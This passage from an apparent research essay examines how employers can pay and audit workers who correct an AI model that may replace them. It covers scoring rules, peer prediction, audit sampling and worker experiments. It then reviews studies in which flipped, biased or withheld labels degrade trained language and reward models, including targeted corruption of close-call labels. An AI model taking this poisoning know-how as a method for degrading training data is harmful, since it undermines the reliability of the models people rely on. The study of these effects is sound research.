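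They also study stakes that come from a bribe, which a large enough budget for paying experts can make unprofitable. In their example, a city will spend between $30 million and $130 million on flood barriers, depending on experts' average forecast of a severe flood. A construction company that earns 5% of the spending may bribe the experts. Keeping a single expert honest takes a budget of $100 million. With 20 experts, the budget falls to $5 million, and with 100 experts, to $1 million, because each expert has less influence on the decision.

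Adding adjusters to a claims desk wouldn't help in the same way. Each new adjuster also has a job to lose, and these stakes don't come from a briber who might give up. If she has as much at stake as the others and the total budget stays the same, her extra stake offsets the benefit of giving each adjuster less influence. Adding people with no stake does reduce the distortion.

### Reports that change the outcome

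All of these payments assume that a report doesn't affect the outcome it is scored against. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. One of their examples is a newspaper's forecast of a bank run, which may lead readers to withdraw their money. They call a forecast honest if it matches the forecaster's belief after accounting for the forecast's own effect.

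An audit has the same problem if the auditor can see the adjuster's report. Suppose that when an adjuster reports an 80% chance that a payout is wrong, the chance that the auditor calls it wrong is also 80%. Each percentage point she adds to her report raises the auditor's chance by 0.2 points, so reporting 90% raises it to 82%. Under the quadratic rule with a maximum deduction of $100, she expects to lose $16 with the honest report and $15.40 with the exaggerated one. She exaggerates even though she has no stake in the model, because influencing the auditor makes the verdict easier to predict.

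Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule rewards a dishonest forecast in some such cases. For yes-or-no questions, special rules can make the error as small as one likes, but the rewards become very uneven, with perhaps millions of dollars at stake for a forecast near two-thirds and a few cents for one near a half. No rule can do this for questions with three or more possible answers. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-paid forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

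In an audit, an insurer can keep an adjuster's answer from influencing the result by hiding it from the auditor. It can't prevent that influence when it asks adjusters which of several changes to the model would work best, because it will act on their answers. According to an earlier theorem, a decision-maker can't reliably choose the best action from a single expert's forecasts of this kind. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) overcomes that limit by having several forecasters compete for a fixed total reward. Competition would probably help less among adjusters who would all lose from the same change.

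### Paying correctors for agreeing with one another

Often the employer never learns the right answer, or learns it too late. Peer prediction instead pays people according to how well their reports match or predict the reports of others. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses the method to evaluate language models, explains that an honest and informed answer provides information about the world, and therefore about what other informed people will answer.

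The simplest version pays two adjusters whenever they give the same answer on a claim. But if the model is right 90% of the time, they can agree on every claim by approving everything. A method called correlated agreement corrects for this. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, describe how it works:

1. Two adjusters judge the same batch of claims separately.
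2. The insurer picks one claim at random as the bonus claim. An adjuster earns a point if her answer on it matches her colleague's.
3. The insurer picks a different claim as the penalty claim. She loses a point if her answer on the bonus claim matches her colleague's answer on the penalty claim.
4. The insurer repeats this for many pairs of claims and pays her according to the average.

An adjuster who approves everything matches her colleague as often on different claims as on the same claim, so her average payment is zero. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* introduced this method in 2016. It proves that no other equilibrium pays more than the honest one, and that honesty pays strictly more than answering without looking at the claims.

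The following table gives the average score at a desk where the model gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong and adjusters can spot every error.

| What the two adjusters do | Match on the same claim | Match on different claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct every error | 100% | 82% | 0.18 |
| Both approve everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both let the same 60 errors pass | 100% | 92.3% | 0.077 |
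| One corrects every error, the other lets 60 pass | 94% | 86.8% | 0.072 |
| Both override every odd-numbered claim | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

If both adjusters pass over the same 60 errors, they earn less than if both were honest. But if only one becomes honest, her score falls from 0.077 to 0.072, so the payment and her stake in the job both give her a reason to keep withholding. They can do this without planning it together, because if each passes over the errors that only an experienced adjuster would notice, they will mostly pass over the same ones.

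The problem is worse in the last row, where adjusters who override claims by file number earn nearly three times as much as honest ones. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that honesty is guaranteed to pay best only if each person has a single piece of information about each case. Real people also see features that are easy to agree on, such as an essay's length or a file's number. Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on people's reports can guarantee that honesty pays best, unless its designer knows in advance how people's information is related. When careful work takes effort, there are always situations in which everyone would be better off coordinating on something irrelevant.

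*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, by Jurca and Faltings, presents payments that resist collusion, but only for yes-or-no reports. It leaves efficient methods for answers with more than two possible values, such as dollar payouts, to later work.

The way employers pay can also undermine peer prediction. Its guarantees concern the average score, but many employers prefer to give a bonus to anyone who scores above a cutoff. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a scheme pays more for agreement on rare answers. Someone who always gives the rarest answer scores lower on average than an honest person but is more likely to get the top score on any one question. Zhang and colleagues suggest turning the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so that the person with the highest average score is also the most likely to win.

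### Comparing reports with a trusted judgement

In a simpler scheme, the employer checks a random share of reports against the judgement of someone it trusts, pays for agreement on those, and pays a fixed amount for the rest. Gao and colleagues prove that this needs no more checks than combining trusted judgements with any of the standard peer-prediction schemes they examine. Peer prediction rewards people for matching the group, so checks have to be frequent enough to outweigh that reward. Without it, they only have to give each person individually enough reason to report honestly.

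How often the insurer has to check claims depends on how much an adjuster loses by reporting honestly. Suppose that reading a claim carefully takes effort she values at $2 and raises her expected payment on a checked claim by $20. Under Gao and colleagues' condition, which doesn't include a stake in the model, the insurer then has to check at least 10% of claims. If an honest report also reduces her job security by an amount worth $5 to her, as in the earlier example, her total loss is $7 and the insurer has to check at least 35%.

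### Planted cases

An employer can get by with fewer trusted judgements if it plants cases whose answers it already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study this for people who compare language model outputs, in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. The company estimates each annotator's effort from their answers to the planted questions and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a test. A related study, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), also considers contracts in which pay changes in proportion to the result.

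Liu and colleagues conclude that planted questions should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary ones. In their experiments on Prolific, a recruitment platform for online studies, such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention check, which tells people to give a particular answer. Adding planted questions brings the company closer to what it could achieve if it saw effort directly, but the improvement is slow because annotators adjust their effort to the test. Quadrupling the number of questions cuts the gap by only a little more than half.

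Planted cases stop working once people recognise them. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, show that colluding workers can exploit the small size of the planted set to identify it. This would be easy at the claims desk, because each real claim normally goes to one adjuster. If two adjusters find that they have both handled the same file, it is probably a plant. They can then correct the planted errors and let the real ones pass. Using each planted file only once would prevent this, but the insurer would need a steady supply of new ones.

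Claims with nearly certain answers are also likely to be easy. An adjuster who corrects easy errors but withholds what she knows about difficult ones would pass the test, even if she couldn't tell which claims were planted. The insurer has the most to learn from difficult claims, but it can't plant those because it has no certain answers for them.

### An audit for the claims desk

A random sample of real claims avoids both problems. If the insurer draws the sample after the adjusters have finished, they can't tell in advance which claims will be checked, and the sample includes difficult claims in their usual proportion.

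In the earlier example of repeated retraining, the two desks' logs ended up looking the same, although the model's true error rate was 4% at the honest desk and 8.9% at the withholding desk. The insurer can use an audit set to tell the desks apart. It wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when the true rate is 4%, and a 90% chance of detecting a rate of 8.9%.

The standard formula for the sample size is

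n = [(1.645 × √(0.04 × 0.96) + 1.282 × √(0.089 × 0.911)) / (0.089 − 0.04)]².

The figures 1.645 and 1.282 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 90% targets. Each square root measures how much a single claim's result varies when the error rate is 4% or 8.9%. The calculation then runs as follows:

- 1.645 × 0.196 = 0.322
- 1.282 × 0.285 = 0.365
- (0.322 + 0.365) / 0.049 = 14.0
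- 14.0² is about 197

The insurer therefore needs about 200 claims. It would expect 8 errors at the honest desk and about 18 at the withholding desk. Because errors come in whole numbers, no alarm threshold meets both targets with 200 claims. If the insurer raises the alarm at 13 errors, the chance of a false alarm is 6% and the chance of detection is 91%. If it waits for 14, the chances are 3% and 86%. A sample of 230 with an alarm at 15 errors meets both targets.

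The insurer hopes to save $36,000 a month by dismissing six adjusters. Rechecking 200 claims at $50 each would cost $10,000, so the insurer can afford to do this at least once before it decides.

This audit measures the model's quality. To measure withholding, the insurer should sample only the claims that adjusters approved. At the withholding desk, adjusters leave errors uncorrected in 4.9% of all claims, or 5.1% of those they approve. An honest desk might still miss errors in 1% of the claims it approves. A sample of about 120 approved claims is enough to tell 5.1% from 1% while meeting the same two targets.

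Neither audit can identify the people responsible. A sample of 200 contains about 17 claims from each of the twelve adjusters, too few to judge any of them. Collecting 200 claims from one adjuster would take more than two months, even if the insurer rechecked all her work. Payments don't require such proof. If each checked claim raises or lowers her pay a little, she earns more on average by correcting honestly, even though one month's checks are too few to tell whether she did.

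The auditors should estimate the right payout without seeing the model's proposal or the adjuster's figure, and the insurer should decide beforehand how large a difference counts as an error. Careless auditors make the audit more expensive because the insurer has to check more claims. If they wrongly fault 3% of correct payouts, the measured error rates become 6.9% and 11.6%, and the insurer needs about 300 claims to tell the two rates apart. The insurer also has to know the auditors' error rate, or it may mistake their errors for the model's.

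### Who can audit

The insurer can hire outside adjusters, but they may not know the local building rules or the customers. It could also ask retired staff, who have no jobs to lose to the model. For some claims it can wait for the repair bill, which shows the cost more reliably than another estimate. Appeals are less useful because claimants who are paid too much seldom appeal.

When only the threatened workers have the expertise, the insurer can give a few of them guaranteed jobs and make them full-time auditors. Protecting two adjusters costs much less than protecting twelve. The auditors should not review claims they handled themselves, and their pay should not depend on what they find. They may still want to protect colleagues, so the insurer should hide who handled each claim and occasionally have an outsider audit the same claim. Managers who want to report that the automation succeeded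 also make poor auditors, because they gain from finding too few errors.

A hierarchy can let a few experts oversee more workers. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) describes a scheme in which a supervisor checks a small top layer of reviewers, who check the layer below them, and so on, so the supervisor's workload stays limited however many people there are. But everyone below the supervisor comes from the same pool of workers. At the claims desk, they would all have a stake in the model's failure, and the incentive at every layer would have to outweigh that stake. If one layer lets errors pass, the people below it lose their reason to report errors.

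### The cost of punishing honest disagreement

Paying people to match an auditor or a colleague can lead them to withhold the knowledge that makes their corrections valuable. Suppose the adjuster who learned by phone that a damaged floor was oak believes the right payout is $10,000, but expects the auditor, who has only the file, to say $7,000. If her pay falls with the square of the gap between her figure and the auditor's, she does best by entering $7,000. This is true even if her job is safe, because the rule pays her to predict the auditor's opinion rather than to estimate the value of the claim.

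*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) uses the example of asking which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but experts know it's Maine. An expert paid for agreeing with others may therefore answer Florida. The paper proposes asking people for both their own answer and what less informed people would say, and paying more for information that is harder to get. This assumes that experts can predict others' mistakes. An experienced adjuster probably can, and could enter $10,000 and predict that most colleagues would say $7,000. The scheme isn't designed for people who want the model to fail, so the insurer would still have to deal with her stake.

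A more direct remedy is to let the adjuster add evidence to the file, such as a photograph of the floor, and to show the auditor that evidence but not the adjuster's figure. The evidence also gives the model the fact it needs to learn from the correction.

Severe penalties make the problem worse. Suppose an auditor disagrees with an honest adjuster on 10% of claims, a low figure given how widely adjusters' estimates of the same claim vary. An honest adjuster with 17 audited claims a month then has an 83% chance of at least one disagreement and can expect 1.7. An adjuster who also approves 4.9% of claims knowing they are wrong can expect about 2.5. If the insurer dismissed people over a single disagreement, it would lose most of its honest adjusters within a month. Those who remained would learn to enter the figure an auditor was least likely to question, which on most claims is the one the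 model proposed.

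## Experiments with workers

The payments and audits described so far rest on assumptions about how people behave when their corrections could cost them money. Experiments have tested some of these assumptions, but none studied people correcting an AI system.

### What workers say they would hold back

Cullen and colleagues, whose bargaining model predicts that workers will hide what they know, also ran a survey experiment. In early 2025 they recruited 1,039 Americans with full-time jobs through Prolific and showed each person one of two animated videos, each about two minutes long. Both videos described what AI can do at work, such as helping with difficult customers and filing expense reports, and warned viewers that it might be able to do some of their own tasks. Only the treatment video explained that employers can train these systems on recordings of their staff, so the comparison measures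 the effect of learning this separately from general worry about AI.

Some viewers understood the message. Cullen and colleagues then asked three multiple-choice questions about what best teaches an AI system to do a job. The treatment group answered 1.6 correctly on average, compared with 1.0 for the control group.

The researchers then asked people how willing they would be to share various things with their employer, and how they would change their work if the employer monitored it more.

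| Response | Control video | Video about training data |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling to document their work in detail | 9.7% | 14.0% |
| Unwilling to record a demonstration of their skills | 12.2% | 14.7% |
| Unwilling to accept more monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% |
| Unwilling to share any work-related personal messages | 18.2% | 23.9% |
| Unwilling to share any personal AI prompts used for work | 17.9% | 24.0% |
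| Would work more slowly if monitored | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Would do lower-quality work if monitored | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| Would make less use of systems the employer can see | 18.2% | 22.9% |

Only the difference in documentation is statistically significant at the 5% level by itself. Averaged over the five kinds of sharing, the share of unwilling people rose from 12.8% to 17.2%, which is also significant. Cullen and colleagues accurately describe this as a 35% increase, but it starts from a low base, and the video did not change most people's answers.

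The answers about quality matter most for corrections. People who had learned that their work could train AI were no more likely to say they would do it badly. They were slightly more likely to say they would hide it, although that difference could be due to chance. At a claims desk, this would mean that workers withhold corrections rather than enter false ones. But few people will admit to planning bad work, even in an anonymous survey, so the 7.7% figure for bad work is probably too low.

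Most participants also had little reason to feel threatened. Only about 6% expected AI to be able to do most of their job without oversight within five years. An adjuster who has heard about the planned cuts at her desk has much more reason to feel threatened. The experiment didn't vary what people had to lose, since both groups held the same kinds of jobs and the video only changed what one group knew about them.

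### What they did when refusing cost money

Stating an intention doesn't commit people to acting on it, so Cullen and colleagues added a test based on a job all the participants actually had, answering surveys for money. They described a venture to build AI systems that answer surveys in people's place, and asked for permission to train one on that day's answers. Of the participants who had seen the video about training data, 8.0% refused, compared with 5.1% of the control group. The difference is small and only marginally significant.

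The researchers also asked what people would charge for a 100-minute survey designed to teach the AI system how they answer questions. The control group asked for $49 on average and the treatment group for $63. The researchers reminded a random half of the participants that they might use somebody else's data if the price was too high, and in that half the control group averaged $37 and the treatment group $42. Neither difference between the two video groups is statistically significant. The reminder lowered the price in both groups, as one would expect if workers who sell their data individually undercut each other.

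A later version of the study, dated March 2026, found a much larger effect. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, it had 971 participants, and the treatment video now said that participants' own survey responses could train AI. When the researchers then offered a $10 bonus for permission to use people's past survey data, 25% of the control group and 41% of the treatment group refused. With about 485 people in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The treatment group was also less willing to take further surveys at their existing wage.

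The refusal rates in the two versions are not directly comparable, because workers in the earlier one were asked about that day's answers and offered nothing for them. The effect may have grown because the newer video was about the job that the offer concerned, while the older one was about office work. An adjuster would probably also react more strongly to news about her own claims model than to a general talk about AI and data.

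It is harder to explain why anyone turned down $10. Each participant's refusal could do very little to stop the AI system, as with a lone corrector among a thousand colleagues, so by the earlier calculation each should have taken the money. Some who refused may have hoped for a better price or miscalculated. Others may have objected to helping build their own replacement, whatever the effect of their contribution. If objections like that are common, lone correctors in large companies will withhold more than the economic models predict.

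However, turning down an offer is legitimate and deceives nobody, and the researchers knew exactly whose data they didn't have. An adjuster who withholds a correction has to approve a figure she knows is wrong, and a claimant may lose money as a result. A worker's refusal to share data therefore doesn't show that she would be willing to withhold corrections. The experiment also recorded only whether people shared their data, not how good their answers were.

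### The same knowledge, for a colleague or for an AI system

Workers may be reluctant to write down what they know for anybody. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment to test whether AI makes a difference. The participants were 61 American-style office professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management. Each worked through a realistic case from their own field, such as a customer who wants a bigger discount than the salesperson may approve. They explained their reasoning and answered questions from two simulated coworkers. A language model then condensed this into reusable instructions, which the participants could correct.

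Half the participants then decided whether other professionals could reuse the material, and half decided whether AI systems could. Of the 31 people asked about other professionals, 30 agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 asked about AI. The gap of 20 percentage points is statistically significant at the 5% level, but it would not have been if one more person in the AI group had agreed. Song and colleagues also asked about a real public repository, as well as an imagined one at work, and got broadly similar results.

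People who agreed to share with AI didn't clearly share less of their material than those who agreed to share with humans. The two groups differed mainly in whether people shared at all, though a sample this small could easily miss a difference in how much they shared. If correctors behaved the same way, an employer would see a few people contribute nothing useful and many contribute normally, rather than everyone's corrections getting slightly worse.

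Fear of replacement came up more often in the AI group's explanations than in the other group's. But the most common worry in both groups was that somebody would apply their knowledge in the wrong situation, and the AI group also doubted that a system could judge nuance. A worker can therefore hold back knowledge because she wants the work done well, and job guarantees and completion payments would not address that concern. Participants expected that being credited, and being able to correct or withdraw their contributions, would increase their willingness to share by a larger amount when the recipient was AI.

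### A better tool that the workers ran down

The closest field test of false feedback about a technology comes from Sialkot, a city in Pakistan whose factories make about 30 million soccer balls a year. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) set out to study how a useful invention spreads between firms, but it hardly spread.

A standard soccer ball has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels. Workers called cutters stamp them out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Hexagons fit together with little waste, but pentagons leave gaps, and cutters usually wasted 20–24% of the sheet. The researchers designed a die that packs pentagons more tightly, so that a sheet yields at least 272 instead of about 250. This lowers the total cost of a ball by about 1%, in an industry where the average profit margin is 8%.

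In May 2012 the researchers divided 132 firms at random into three groups. They gave the new die to 35 firms, $300 in cash (the value of the die) to 18, and nothing to 79. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 firms given the die had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. One firm that got nothing had also adopted the die and bought 40 of them.

When the researchers asked owners why they weren't using the die, the most common answer was that their employees resisted it. More than 90% of firms paid cutters by the piece, with no reward for saving material. The new die slowed cutters down while they learned to use it, and they didn't know whether they would regain their speed. The owner would keep the savings while the cutter's pay fell. Some cutters therefore told owners that the die was no good. The firm that bought 40 dies paid its cutters a fixed salary plus a bonus.

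The new die could save enough money to make both owners and cutters better off. Cutters' wages came to about half a percent of the cost of a ball. Even if the die had doubled the time it took to cut pentagons, labour would have added only about 0.15% to the cost, against material savings of about 1%. A cutter who earned $150 a month and produced a tenth less with the die would lose $15 a month, while the median firm would save about $413. An owner who knew this could easily have compensated him, but an owner who believed his cutter wouldn't have known there were savings to share. Atkin and colleagues suggest that owners either didn't think of changing how they paid people or found it more trouble than it seemed worth.

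### A month's pay for showing that it worked

In September 2013 the researchers tested whether pay was the obstacle. Thirty-one of the firms that had received the die were still in business. The researchers reminded 16 of them about the die's benefits and offered another demonstration. They gave the other 15 the same reminder, explained the conflict of interest to the owner, and offered a one-off bonus to one cutter and one printer, whose work also had to change slightly. The cutter would get $150 and the printer $120, roughly a month's earnings, if they showed the owner that they could use the die competently.

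| | Bonus offered | Reminder only |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the group | 15 | 16 |
| Firms that had not yet adopted the die | 13 | 13 |
| Of these, accepted the bonus offer | 8 | – |
| Of these, adopted within six months | 5 | 0 |

One more firm in the reminder group adopted the die in the following six months. Atkin and colleagues estimate that the offer raised the probability of adoption by 27 to 32 percentage points. The sample is tiny, but if the same five firms would have adopted the die anyway, chance would have put all five in the bonus group only about one time in fifty.

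The $270 in bonuses was worth about 20 days of savings at the median firm. The offer resembles a completion payment, since the worker gets a lump sum for making the technology work, not for saying that it does. It also served as a check, because the owner had to attend the demonstration and saw the result himself. Only the owners in the bonus group had heard the researchers explain why their workers might mislead them. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money, the demonstration and the explanation. Atkin and colleagues argue that drawing owners' attention to the die was not enough to explain the result, since a simple reminder had no effect within six months.

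The evidence that workers gave false feedback is also weaker than the evidence that the offer worked. The researchers randomised the offer, but they learned about the false feedback from conversations with firms and later surveys of owners and employees. They didn't measure how often cutters misled owners or by how much.

### How far the result carries over to corrections

The cutters had much less to lose than a claims adjuster. The die put part of their pay at risk for a time, but not their jobs, and Atkin and colleagues expected it to slightly increase demand for skilled cutters. A bonus of a month's earnings probably exceeded what most of them stood to lose. For an adjuster with $50,000 at stake, a month's pay would cover only a small part of the loss. The experiment supports paying people what the technology costs them, but it doesn't show that small payments are enough when the technology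 ends their jobs.

The cutters' feedback also influenced only the owner's decision about whether to use the die and didn't change the die itself. An owner who rejected it and changed his mind a year later missed a year of savings but could still get the full benefit from then on. False corrections to an AI system make the model worse, so an insurer that discovers the problem late has to find clean data and retrain it.

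On the other hand, misleading an owner took a single conversation, while an adjuster who wants to hold back a model has to do it on claim after claim, leaving a record each time. She can also do what the cutters did and tell her manager that the model is no good. But if she approves its errors in the log while complaining about it in meetings, the two accounts contradict each other, and an audit could show which is right.

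Owners in Sialkot could have run such an audit in minutes by counting the pentagons cut from one sheet. Most relied on their workers' word instead, which suggests that employers may not think to check feedback even when they easily can.

### Holding back in the laboratory

Field studies seldom show how much a worker could have done if she had tried. Laboratory experiments can, and several have tested the ratchet effect, in which people hold back to avoid worse terms later.

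In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), participants played employers and workers over more than one period. Workers had information about their own productivity that employers lacked, and employers could use what they learned early on to offer worse terms later. Without competition, workers substantially restricted their output. Introducing competition in the later period almost eliminated this effect, whether the market favoured employers or workers.

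Both results make sense. If employers compete for workers, a worker who has shown what she can do can leave when her employer imposes worse terms. If workers compete for jobs, their later pay will be low whatever they reveal about their ability, so they gain nothing by hiding it.

For correctors, competition between employers helps only while other employers still need people. A skilled adjuster has less at stake if she can move to another insurer when her own replaces her, but if every insurer is training a similar model, the others may not be hiring. The result for competing workers also suggests that adjusters have no financial reason to hold the model back if their insurer will close their desk on a fixed date, however good the model is by then. They still might not correct it carefully.

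Cardella and Depew (2018), in *Output restriction and the ratchet effect*, paid people by the piece for real work and varied how they evaluated productivity. Workers restricted their output when they were evaluated individually. When they were evaluated as a group, they restricted it only if they could talk to each other.

Suppose an extra piece of work earns a worker $10 now but raises her later target enough to cost her $12. She is better off not doing it. If six people instead share a target based on their average output, her extra piece raises the target by only a sixth as much. She earns $10 now and loses $2 later, so she does it, which also costs each of her five colleagues $2. If all six reason this way, each earns $10 and loses $12, and all would have been better off holding back. To do that, they need a way to agree to hold back, and talking to each other can provide one.

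Correction resembles the group version of the experiment, because everyone's corrections feed the same model and its progress threatens all their jobs. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that correctors who don't coordinate will do little to protect their jobs. It also suggests that companies can't count on this, since twelve adjusters in one office talk every day and could coordinate. A company whose correctors work remotely and have never met may get better data, though that would be a poor reason to keep them apart.

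An employer can also accidentally turn the group version into the individual one. If the insurer uses each adjuster's log to decide whether the model can take over her kind of claim, her corrections threaten her own job much more than her colleagues' jobs. She has a reason to hold back even without coordinating with anyone. That reason would be weaker if the insurer judged the model on the whole desk's claims and spread the job cuts across the desk.

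The laboratory results concern how much people produce, not how accurate their work is. Producing less harms nobody else in these experiments, whereas a bad correction can harm a claimant. The participants also faced a worse deal in the next round rather than the loss of a career.

### The experiment that is missing

There appears to be no published experiment in which people corrected a real model, the model was retrained on their corrections, and they stood to lose money if it improved. Cullen and colleagues measured what people would share but didn't train a model on it. Song and colleagues turned people's knowledge into instructions for AI but didn't test whether the instructions worked. The participants in Sühr and colleagues' knapsack study had nothing to gain if the model failed.

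The existing experiments agree that people contribute less when they learn that an employer may use what they contribute against them. The amount depends on what they expect to lose and on whether they can act together. In Sialkot, an offer that included compensation and a demonstration changed the outcome. The experiments don't show how many errors a threatened adjuster would let pass, or how much worse the next model would be.

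Researchers could run an experiment at moderate cost by recruiting people to correct a model's answers to problems with known solutions, and promising half of them well-paid further work that ends if the retrained model passes a test. Because the researchers would know every right answer, they could count the errors each person let through and measure the damage to the model directly. If people without the promise let 10% of errors pass, people with it let 15% pass, and individual rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 140 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Two more groups, one offered a completion payment and the other audited, would bring the total to about 560, fewer than Cullen and colleagues recruited for either version of their study.

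To test whether correctors coordinate, researchers would have to let them talk in groups that each train their own model. A group of twelve would then count as one observation instead of twelve, so the experiment would need more participants.

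## Experiments on models trained with distorted feedback

The importance of false corrections depends on how much they change the next model. Researchers have measured this by altering some of the labels in ordinary training data and comparing the resulting model with one trained on the original labels. Because the researchers choose the alterations, these experiments show how much damage a given distortion does, but not how often workers distort their corrections. The damage depends on the pattern of the false labels as much as on their number.

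### Random errors

Suppose people compare 1,000 similar pairs of outputs, and output A is better every time. If 30% of the labels flip at random, 700 still favour A, so the model learns the right answer with less confidence. If 50% flip, the labels favour neither output, so the model can't learn from them which is better.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models trained with distorted feedback. Both used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Another AI model then judged how often the trained model's answers beat a set of comparison answers.

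| Model and task | Study | Win rate, no added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), dialogue | Nishimori and colleagues | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion), dialogue | Wang and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion), summaries | Wang and colleagues | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 3 (1.7 billion), dialogue | Wang and colleagues | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |

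Wang and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier version, so a win rate of 50% would mean that preference training had not improved the model. Measured from that baseline, flipping 40% of the labels removed nearly three-quarters of the gain on summaries. The two studies used different judges and comparison answers, which may explain why similar models lost such different amounts. The original labels also contained errors, so the true share of wrong labels differed from the share in the table.

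In some reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and a checker marks its answers right or wrong. Studies of this method seem to disagree about how much random marking errors matter. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with a prediction that errors mainly slow learning as long as the marks still favour right answers on balance. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error. Accuracy fell measurably when 20–30% of the marks were wrong, and when 50% were wrong, even improved algorithms ended 3.1–7.3% below ordinary training on clean data. Both findings can be true, because a model that learns more slowly is also less accurate if training stops at a fixed time, as it does when an insurer retrains every month.

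The damage can also be hard to notice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on about 160,000 pairs of chatbot replies. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the smaller model's scores for better and worse replies. Halving the larger model's gap took swapping 33%. But swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy at picking the better reply by only 0.9 percentage points.

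Wu then used the smaller reward model to pick the best of up to 64 replies. With half of the labels swapped, its choices were no better than random, yet the scores it gave them kept rising as it had more replies to choose from. An employer who judged progress by those scores would wrongly conclude that the replies were improving.

### A consistent lean

Random errors partly cancel out because some are too high and others too low. But if every adjuster enters payouts 20% too low, more data only teaches the model the low figures more precisely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reward models are likely to learn any bias that raters share, and that larger datasets don't reliably prevent this. It relies on earlier research into supervised learning, not on an experiment with distorted corrections.

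*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which studies reward models trained on graded ratings, reports that a systematic shift in the ratings hardly affected the models, while random labels did much more damage. The average score on a standard test was 0.80 when 25% of the labels were random, 0.72 when 75% were, and 0.53 when all were. Guessing would score 0.5.

A shift in how people use a rating scale can leave the order of the outputs unchanged, and the test measures only that order. A claims model also has to get the amount right. If every adjuster takes $1,000 off every payout, the model will still rank the claims correctly, but it will underpay all of them.

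Nishimori and colleagues prove that another kind of bias is equivalent to random error. If a labeller tends to favour whichever output comes first, training can swap the positions at random so that the errors go in both directions. They assume that the chance of an error doesn't depend on the case. Adjusters protecting their jobs would probably violate that assumption by distorting their feedback on some kinds of claim more than others.

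### Difficult and rare cases

An adjuster who handles all the boat claims can keep the model bad at them by giving false labels. If boat claims make up 2% of all claims, this lowers the model's overall accuracy by at most two percentage points. If the same number of false labels were spread at random over all claims, honest labels on similar claims would outweigh them.

Wu tested a related pattern by swapping labels only on close calls, the 30% of pairs where the two replies had the most similar scores. The smaller reward model then reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs. Swapping labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest differences reversed only 23%. Swapping half of all labels at random, which makes them meaningless, reversed 44%, so distorting the close calls did almost as much damage.

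An auditor can seldom fault an adjuster for her answer on a close call, so false corrections on close calls are the safest for her to make. They may also be among the most harmful to the model.

### Missing corrections

When adjusters approve outputs without checking them, the model trains on its own answers. Xie and Zhang, who studied a college that retrains its admissions model every year, also analysed the case where most labels come from the model itself. Applicants improve their applications to suit last year's model, which then labels more of them as qualified. Those labels enter the training data, so the next model accepts more applicants. In several tests with only one human label for every 20 from the model, the model eventually accepted nearly everybody. The share of applicants who were really qualified could fall at the same time.

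In the earlier example of adjusters who approve everything, a small share of true labels was enough to correct the model, but the claims didn't change in response to the model. If claimants learn which descriptions get a claim paid, an insurer's model could drift as the college's did.

A model can still learn if adjusters approve only some of its errors. If they approve every correct payout and 60% of the wrong ones, approval is still evidence that a payout is right, though weaker than approval from honest adjusters. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) separates two kinds of error in such feedback. False positives are wrong answers that get rewarded, like errors that adjusters let pass, and false negatives are right answers that get penalised, like false overrides. The paper cites research in which an imbalance between the two caused severe mode collapse, in which the model kept giving a narrow range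 of answers.

### Robots and imperfect operators

*Q-OIL* studied real corrections in robotics, though the operators had no known reason to hold the robot back. Eight people supervised a simulated robot and usually took over after its progress had stalled for a while, not after a single poor move. A move that an operator lets pass is therefore not necessarily a good one.

In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared several training methods on real robots. One task was to hang a decorative knot on a small hook, which even the operators found difficult. A robot that only imitated its operator dropped to a 40% success rate as poor corrections accumulated. A robot trained with the researchers' own method reached 100% after an hour.

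This method estimates how much the operator's movements vary in each situation. The robot stays close to those movements where they are consistent and relies more on what has led to success where they vary. But consistency indicates quality only if the operator is trying to help. Adjusters who always shaded the same kind of claim in the same way would look reliable, and the method would follow them closely.

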